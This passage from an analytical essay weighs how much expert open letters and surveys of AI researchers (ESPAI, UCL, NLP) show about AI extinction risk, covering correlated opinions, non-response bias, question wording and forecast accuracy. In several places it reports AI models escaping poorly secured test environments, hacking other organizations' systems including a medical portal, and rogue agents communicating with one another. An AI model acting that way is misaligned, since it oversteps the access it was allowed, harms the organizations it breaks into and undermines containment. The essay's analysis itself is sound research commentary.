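| 0.01 | 78 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

If signatories' errors are even slightly correlated, doubling the length of the list adds little evidence. However many people sign, they count as at most 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between their errors. For a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 5. A few people with different training and funders would add more evidence than hundreds more names from the same circle.

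The formula applies to averaged estimates. Signatories of the CAIS statement gave no estimates to average, so the formula is only an analogy here. The value of r for them is also unknown, and it can't be inferred from how much they agree, because people who each correctly saw the same danger would also agree.

Treating every signature as independent evidence is a real mistake, though. If each signature on its own would multiply a reader's odds by 1.5, treating all 350 as independent would multiply the odds by a number with 62 digits, which is absurd. Five independent judgments would multiply the odds by about 7.6, and 19 by about 2,200. Even those figures are too high, because they don't account for the people who would have refused to sign.

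### Two late changes of mind

A shared background does not explain Hinton's and Bengio's views very well. Both had spent decades among AI researchers, and for most of that time neither was known for warning about extinction. They publicly changed their minds late in their careers, after seeing what the new language models could do.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, as he left Google, that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Language models had surprised him, for example by explaining why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital systems have a large advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of the same model can learn different things and share what they learn directly, while people have to explain things to one another slowly in words.

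Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years without acting on them. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he shortened his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from decades or centuries to years or decades. He has written that he had avoided facing the arguments earlier, partly because it is painful for a researcher to think that his own work could do great harm.

Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is easier to explain as a response to new evidence than as fear absorbed from their colleagues, which we would expect to have happened much sooner. That makes their warnings stronger evidence than the signature of someone who has worried about AI since graduate school. But they have been friends and collaborators for decades and changed their minds within months of each other, so they are not two fully independent witnesses. LeCun, who knew the technology just as well, wasn't persuaded.

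The new models convinced them that AI smarter than people might arrive soon, but GPT-4 gave them much less evidence about whether such an AI would kill everyone. It is reasonable to ignore a danger that seems a century away and take it seriously when it seems close, but the argument that this danger is lethal was old and had not moved them before.

Hinton estimates that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity within the next few decades. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, said that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

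The bus comparison is a good argument for making the risk a priority, and it would work almost as well if the chance were 1%. It doesn't show that 10% is the right number, so Huang's complaint about the figure is fair, but his remark about the predictions isn't. Hinton pointed out that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue AI agents that communicate with one another as science fiction, and by October 2026 there had been a real case.

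### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Later organizers made more specific demands than CAIS had. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

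The institute recruited a politically mixed group of prominent people for the launch. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. Bengio and Russell also signed, as did five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the CAIS statement, which called extinction risk a priority, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

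Members of the public could also sign, and the Future of Life Institute asked its supporters to share the link. The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. As with the Pause letter, the total mostly measures how widely the appeal spread.

The institute published an opinion poll with the statement. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the launch by saying that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence "and experts want to ban it". But a person can dislike the status quo without opposing a race. The poll also surveyed the public, not experts, and the signatures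 showed that some experts wanted a ban but not how common that view was among experts.

Organizers know that fewer people will sign a letter that asks for more. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi praised a letter by employees of leading AI companies for balancing what it said against who would sign it. Among other things, he admired the writers' choice not to spell out the full scope of the existential threats. A letter that never mentions extinction may therefore have many signatories who fear it.

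*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has 420 signatories from 34 countries. Nearly all are academics, and many work on computer security. The letter followed incidents in which AI models escaped from poorly secured test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, said that he and his colleagues drafted the text after talking to people in both the AI and security communities (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Nearly 70 signatories, about one in six, were Canadian, which suggests that the letter spread partly through the drafters' own contacts.

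They asked developers to immediately adopt strong containment for models capable of hacking and to keep those models disconnected from the internet by default. They asked governments and experts to help set up an international body to standardize alignment and containment methods and keep a record of failures. They also wanted developers to be required to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

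Anyone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could still support all three. The scientists acknowledged that the incidents could be evidence of badly aligned models or of careless security, and they wanted work on both problems. This is close to LeCun's own diagnosis of engineering failure, but Reuters noted that he did not sign.

Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and the 2026 letter, so adding the lists together would count each of them three times. The security researchers are a more useful addition because many of them come from a field with its own training and journals, and they were judging past events in a subject they know well. Their signatures are good evidence that AI companies were not containing their models properly, but very weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, which the letter did not cover.

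## What surveys of AI researchers found and how far to trust them

A survey's advantage over a list of signatures depends on its response rate and the wording of its questions.

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey led to headlines in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

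### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

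That response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. The analysis predicted a lower rate, around 10%, for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

AI Impacts took several steps to attract people with no special interest in the subject. It paid respondents $50, or gave the equivalent to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. A pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered it, because the emails included some of the organizers' names and linked to their earlier, widely publicized surveys.

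To keep the survey short, the organizers gave each person a random selection of the questions, so a few hundred people answered some questions and more than 2,000 answered others. The lower counts do not mean that people skipped awkward questions, since on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### What the researchers answered

Almost everyone answered a general question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build it and divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

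Each person also received one of three more direct questions about the probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One question gave the cause as "future AI advances", another gave the same cause but added "within the next 100 years", and the third gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
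|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same outcome from inability to control AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last row is odd. Failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median was twice as high, and it was also higher in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong probably raised the estimates by making disaster easier to imagine.

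The researchers also disagreed widely with one another. In answer to the general question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58%, including 48% of those optimists, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many AI researchers expected things to go well but were not confident of avoiding disaster, and someone with that view could easily sign the CAIS statement.

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome had also been 5% in 2016 and in the summer of 2022. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, the Pause letter and the CAIS statement, so the publicity of 2023 does not fully explain researchers' concern. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance even fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

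The median stayed the same over seven years because so many respondents chose a number near 5%. In 2023, about a fifth of them gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of those presumably wrote 5% because it is a round number. A median in the middle of such a cluster can stay the same while opinion on either side of it changes a good deal, so the constant median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems.

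### Misunderstandings and the pace of progress

Some other answers suggest less alarm among researchers. AI Impacts asked 671 of the respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks were "due to misunderstandings of AI research". Of these, 11% said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent.

More than half of the researchers asked thought that concerns about future AI came largely from misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. The question also covered every kind of concern about future AI, including lost jobs. A researcher could think that most popular fears come from films and still put a 5% chance on disaster. But given these answers, it would be wrong to cite the survey as the profession's endorsement of the public warnings.

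AI Impacts also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress.

If 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and only 35% preferred slower progress, then at least a fifth saw that much danger and still did not want to slow down. People who fear AI often say they can't slow down because less careful rivals would get ahead, but the question ruled out that reason by specifying that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Perhaps these researchers expected large benefits from AI, or doubted that a slower pace would make it safer.

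Respondents agreed more about research. About 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

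The answer about safety research is closer to what the CAIS signatories asserted than any of the probabilities are. It supports their claim that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, and respondents could give it without estimating that risk. But AI Impacts' examples of safety research included making AI systems easier to interpret, which someone might want for reasons unrelated to extinction.

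### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey overstates how common worry is.

Suppose there are 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 are worried. If 30% of the worried ones answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, the organizers will hear from 60 worried researchers and 90 others. They will report that 40% of researchers are worried when the true figure is about 18%. In general,

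true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

where s is the share the survey reports and k is how many times as likely the worried researchers are to answer.

A much smaller difference in response rates would change the survey's best-known result. On the general question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (k > 0.58/0.42), they make up less than half of all researchers, and the median for all researchers is below 5%.

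To see how little that is, we can suppose that exactly half of all researchers would give at least 5%. If 17.5% of them answered the survey and 12.5% of the others did, the overall response rate would be 15% and about 58% of the answers would be 5% or higher, which matches what AI Impacts found. With the same survey results, a slightly larger gap between the two response rates would mean that the true median was below 5%.

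| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with others | True share giving at least 5%, if the survey reports 58% | True share giving at least 10%, if the survey reports 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 73% | 55% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 50% | 30% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 32% | 17% |

Nobody knows the real value of k. AI Impacts looked for signs of bias by using public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This partly supports the suspicion of Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she did.

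Neither gap seems to have affected the results much. The median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia, and respondents with over 1,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median was higher, at 10%, among researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia. People in Asia were a little less likely to respond, so correcting for that would raise the overall estimate slightly.

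These comparisons can only detect bias that goes with a person's job, seniority, sex or region. If researchers who think the whole subject is silly are less likely to answer the survey than otherwise similar colleagues, the comparisons won't show it.

Some people did stay out of the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has acknowledged that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited.

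Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. On the extreme assumption that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, just enough to lower the median. Grace pointed out in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to critics, that extinction does not come up until the third page, and many of these people had probably left by then. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

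### Respondents who had barely considered the subject

Grace's best argument against serious bias is that people with little interest in the topic gave the same median estimate as respondents overall. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (for people who had discussed it a few times), the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, as it was for all respondents.

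Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because they are worried about it, so the 5% median did not come from a group of deeply worried people.

But this defense of the sample weakens the answers as evidence. A researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject has not applied any expertise to it, and their answer of 5% may mean little more than that they find extinction unlikely but aren't sure. They might well have written 5% even if the true risk were one in a million. If so, the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

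Respondents who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Their answers are the most informed, but these respondents are also the most likely to have selected themselves. Grace and colleagues, discussing a similar pattern in the general question, say that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already concerned.

Self-selection can change survey results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. These people had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so their answers can't be taken to represent any other group's. They also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges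 instead of writing a number, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

Even allowing for non-response, the 2023 survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few famous people. More than 1,500 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 1,000 gave it at least 10%. If every researcher who did not answer would have given less than 5%, those 1,500 would still be about 8% of everyone AI Impacts could reach, and far more researchers than the CAIS list contains. The survey is much weaker evidence that the typical researcher's estimate is 5%.

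### Objections to the questions and the funders

Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. He is right that not every AI researcher expects this. In a 2024 survey by a team at University College London, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human abilities, was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. But only the general question about outcomes required this assumption. The three direct questions about extinction did not, and the answers to them were at least as high, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

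Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. Respondents may indeed have had very different disasters in mind, as may the signatories of the CAIS statement. But a more specific question would not necessarily have lowered the numbers, since the version of the question that specified a loss of control had the highest median.

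A more basic complaint is that respondents were guessing. Dietterich doubted that most of them were doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and a reason to study the danger properly. She thinks the survey is valuable mainly because it disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that belief were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax. The survey does disprove it, whether or not the 5% figure is accurate.

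The funding has also attracted suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which also funded CAIS, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

Grace replied that money for this kind of work was easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone. To reduce bias, the team spent much of its funding, roughly $100,000 in all, on paying respondents. She has also written an essay setting out counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

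The first of these replies is less reassuring than the others. A foundation doesn't need to pressure researchers if it can fund those who already share its interests. That could easily affect which questions they ask, and a different team might have left extinction out. It is harder to see how a foundation could affect the answers of 2,778 strangers. AI Impacts registered its plans for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and the anonymized data, so critics can check the analysis for bias. It also reported the result about misunderstandings, which a campaigner would be unlikely to want.

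### Extinction and disempowerment

The headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity misreport the question. Respondents estimated the combined probability of human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who put 1% on everybody dying and 4% on people surviving under the permanent control of machines would answer 5%, which is five times their estimate for extinction.

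AI Impacts deliberately included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity. Grace lists this as one of the survey's real limitations, because the answers don't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the proportion is low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

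The difference between extinction and permanent subjection to machines may not matter much to a government deciding whether to take AI seriously, since both would be catastrophes. It matters more to anyone using the survey to support the CAIS statement, which refers only to extinction. The two outcomes may also have different causes. People could lose power gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without any AI system trying to harm them. An expert might find that plausible and still think extinction is absurd.

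### How the format changes the answer

Changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey too. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

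Even the answer format affected the forecasts. On the question about tasks, respondents asked for the number of years until a 10%, 50% or 90% chance gave answers that implied an even chance within 17 years. Those asked for the probability by fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. If researchers had stable estimates, the format should not have made this much difference.

The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI. Some participants first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

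With eight billion people alive, an estimated 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives. If that estimate were a million times too high, the expected loss would be 400 lives, and AI would hardly belong on a list with pandemics and nuclear war.

Grace doubts that anything like this happened with the AI researchers. People who believe the chance is one in a million but feel they should enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. If exposure to other small risks lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower numbers than others, but they give somewhat higher ones. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

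These are reasonable points, but most of them concern people who already have a number in mind and have trouble writing it down. People with no definite estimate may take a cue from the format. A percentage box brings to mind numbers such as 5 and 10, while lightning strikes and "1 in X" bring to mind much smaller ones. It isn't clear that either prompt makes answers more accurate. The participants were also laypeople, and researchers with mathematical training may be less influenced by the format. Giving half of the next ESPAI sample the "1 in X" version would be an easy way to test this.

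### What other surveys found

Other teams have asked AI researchers about catastrophe, with different questions and usually fewer responses.

| Survey | Year | Number of answers | Share of target group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% | Median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| NLP survey | 2022 | 327 | 5% | 36% found an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
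| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Medians of 5% or 10% |
| University College London | 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Their survey used the same five outcomes as AI Impacts and had a better response rate, but the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Grace and colleagues describe earlier surveys as broadly in line with their own, although this median is less than half of theirs. AI Impacts had already found 5% in 2016, so a change in opinion between 2019 and 2022 would not easily explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that the median varies by a few percentage points depending on who responds.

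The NLP survey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. This is hard to compare with ESPAI, because one person might call a 5% chance plausible and another might not. Nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, so those who agreed may not have thought extinction plausible. But the result suggests that many researchers in the field most responsible for chatbots thought such a catastrophe far-fetched, at least in the year before the warnings of 2023.

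*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London survey, seems at first to contradict ESPAI. It invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence.

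The question can't support so strong a conclusion. Someone who thinks that AI will certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of ending civilization could sensibly name misinformation as their main worry. ESPAI respondents had similar priorities, so the two surveys' results are more alike than their authors seem to think. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh of eleven scenarios for extreme concern.

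The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A separate category for alignment and control had another 4%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. The five categories together come to 12% at most, since some answers were in more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Even 12% is a small minority, and it would be misleading to call extinction AI researchers' main worry.

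O'Donovan and colleagues also criticized ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for hiding the researchers' uncertainty behind probabilities. The second criticism applies to the headlines but not to the paper, in which Grace and colleagues emphasize how much respondents disagreed.

Non-response is a bigger problem for the London survey than for ESPAI. The team reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers it analyzed are about 4% of those invited. The team offered no payment for taking part. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Low response is common in this kind of research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 experts and heard from about 10%.

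Interviews avoid some of the problems with wording, because researchers can explain what they mean. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. But 25 prominent people are too few to represent the whole field, and one of the interviewers, David Krueger, had proposed the CAIS statement. The interviews are better evidence of what well-placed researchers fear than of how many others agree.

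### More recent results

The published ESPAI answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but Grace still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog listed none in January 2026. The 2023 respondents had not seen AI agents break out of test environments and hack other organizations, or AI systems take over much of the work of AI research. Some of them would probably give different numbers today, though the fall between 2022 and 2023 shows that rapid progress does not always make researchers more worried.

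A newer survey, reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, compared with 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023.

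## Whether machine-learning researchers are experts on this question

The researchers who answered ESPAI gave extinction, or something as bad, a chance of a few percent. Their answers deserve more weight than a layperson's only if the researchers know something relevant that a layperson doesn't. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI. They also think these researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. These descriptions can both be right because the question draws on several subjects and the researchers have studied only some of them.

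### Four kinds of knowledge

To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, a person needs to know how current systems work, how fast they will improve, whether people can control much more capable ones, and how societies respond to danger.

A publication record in machine learning is good evidence that someone knows how current systems work, but that knowledge can be narrow. A researcher who has spent ten years on medical images may know little more about AI agents than an attentive newspaper reader does.

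The record is less informative about the pace of improvement. Researchers see progress in their own area before the public does, but the pace also depends on investment, chip supply and discoveries nobody has made yet.

Machine-learning researchers are most reliable about controlling AI when they describe what their field can't do. AI Impacts asked them whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. When researchers say that they can't fully inspect what a model has learned, they are describing the limits of their own tools, and outsiders should believe them. Few of them work on whether better tools will arrive in time, or whether a far more capable system would resist correction.

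Publishing a machine-learning paper is not evidence that a researcher understands how societies respond to danger. Historians, political scientists and emergency planners are more likely to understand this, but none of them has studied an AI catastrophe either.

The gaps matter because the estimates multiply. For an extinction that follows from losing control of an AI system,

P(extinction) = P(capable system) × P(loss of control, given such a system) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

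Suppose a researcher puts these three probabilities at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.25, which multiply to 4.5%, close to the ESPAI median. A colleague who agrees about the technology but thinks people would nearly always manage to shut the system down might put the last one at 0.01 and get 0.18%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 25 because they disagree about what people would do, not about machine learning.

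### The argument that nobody has this expertise

A more radical objection is that no one is an expert on this question. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the CAIS statement, makes this objection with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works with him at Princeton, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government should act on a probability only if the forecaster can justify it. They consider three possible justifications and reject all of them for extinction from AI.

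An inductive estimate comes from counting similar cases. A car insurer can estimate a young driver's risk of an accident because it has records of many other young drivers. Extinction from AI has no comparable set of past cases, so any estimate would depend heavily on which loosely similar events someone chose to count.

A deductive estimate comes from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has hit before, because they understand how it moves. There is no such theory of how AI systems, companies and governments will affect one another.

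That leaves subjective estimates, or personal judgments. These can be useful when the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. But forecasters demonstrate calibration on questions that come up often and are settled soon, such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill carries over to rare, unprecedented events, and they call the resulting numbers "pseudo-quantification".

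It is hard to tell from track records who is better at estimating the chances of rare events. One forecaster might give each of 20 unrelated catastrophes a 5% chance, while another gives each 0.5%. If none happens, that outcome had a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, under the first forecaster's estimates and 0.995²⁰, or 90%, under the second's. The likelihood ratio favors the second forecaster by only about 2.5. Extinction is a single question, and even twenty resolved questions would barely separate two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

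The best reply is that the people who build AI systems see them and their failures before anyone else does. OpenAI took months to disclose that its agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal, and until then its staff had evidence about how well such systems can be controlled that no outside forecaster could have used. An engineer who has watched a dozen such failures can base concern on them, rather than on a count of past extinctions or a feeling alone.

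This reply works for only some experts. Most academics who publish on machine learning have no access to unreleased models, so it can't justify giving extra weight to the typical ESPAI respondent. It also supports greater worry better than it supports any particular probability of extinction. An engineer who sees agents escape from a test environment should worry more about control, but she can't infer from this whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%.

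Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the precision of the estimates, but their argument is weaker as a reason for governments to hold back. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk it may be too late, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also argue that restrictive policies are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Their argument about estimates also has little force against the CAIS statement, which gave no probability.

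### Scoring the forecasts about progress

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but some of researchers' forecasts about the pace of AI can be checked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each task received around 250 estimates. The combined forecasts gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The table shows those six, with dates calculated from the waiting times Grace and colleagues reported, and two tasks that respondents expected sooner.

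| Task | Year by which researchers gave it an even chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification | 2028 | Met, probably in 2025 |
| Fine-tune (further train) an open-source language model, from a one-sentence instruction | 2028 | Met, probably in 2025 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 | Unclear |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Probably met in 2026 |
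| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up to conference standard | 2042 | Probably met in 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2045 | Partly met in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Met in 2026, about 24 years early |

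Several of these verdicts are debatable. The evidence on machine-learning research comes largely from company data that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its own research AI systems now do.

The mathematical result is much easier to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid.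 OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September.

AI Impacts' wording required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge contributed to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge could refuse to count the Riemann proof on its own, but the milestone required only that a leading laboratory could solve any one of a list of long-standing problems within a year. After the autumn of 2026, it would be unreasonable to say that this was still out of reach.

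The theorem-proving milestone has a different complication, which is that it requires AI systems to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. AI systems now prove results far beyond the standard of an ordinary journal paper, but a human mathematician, Riemann, posed the Riemann hypothesis.

None of the forecast years in the table has arrived yet. A score made in 2026 can therefore show which tasks AI did earlier than forecast, but not which it will do later, and house wiring may be one of those. This makes the record look more lopsided than it may be in the end. Still, if the forecasts had been about right, we would expect AI to do very few of the six hardest tasks within three years. It has done one and probably two more.

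### Errors in both directions

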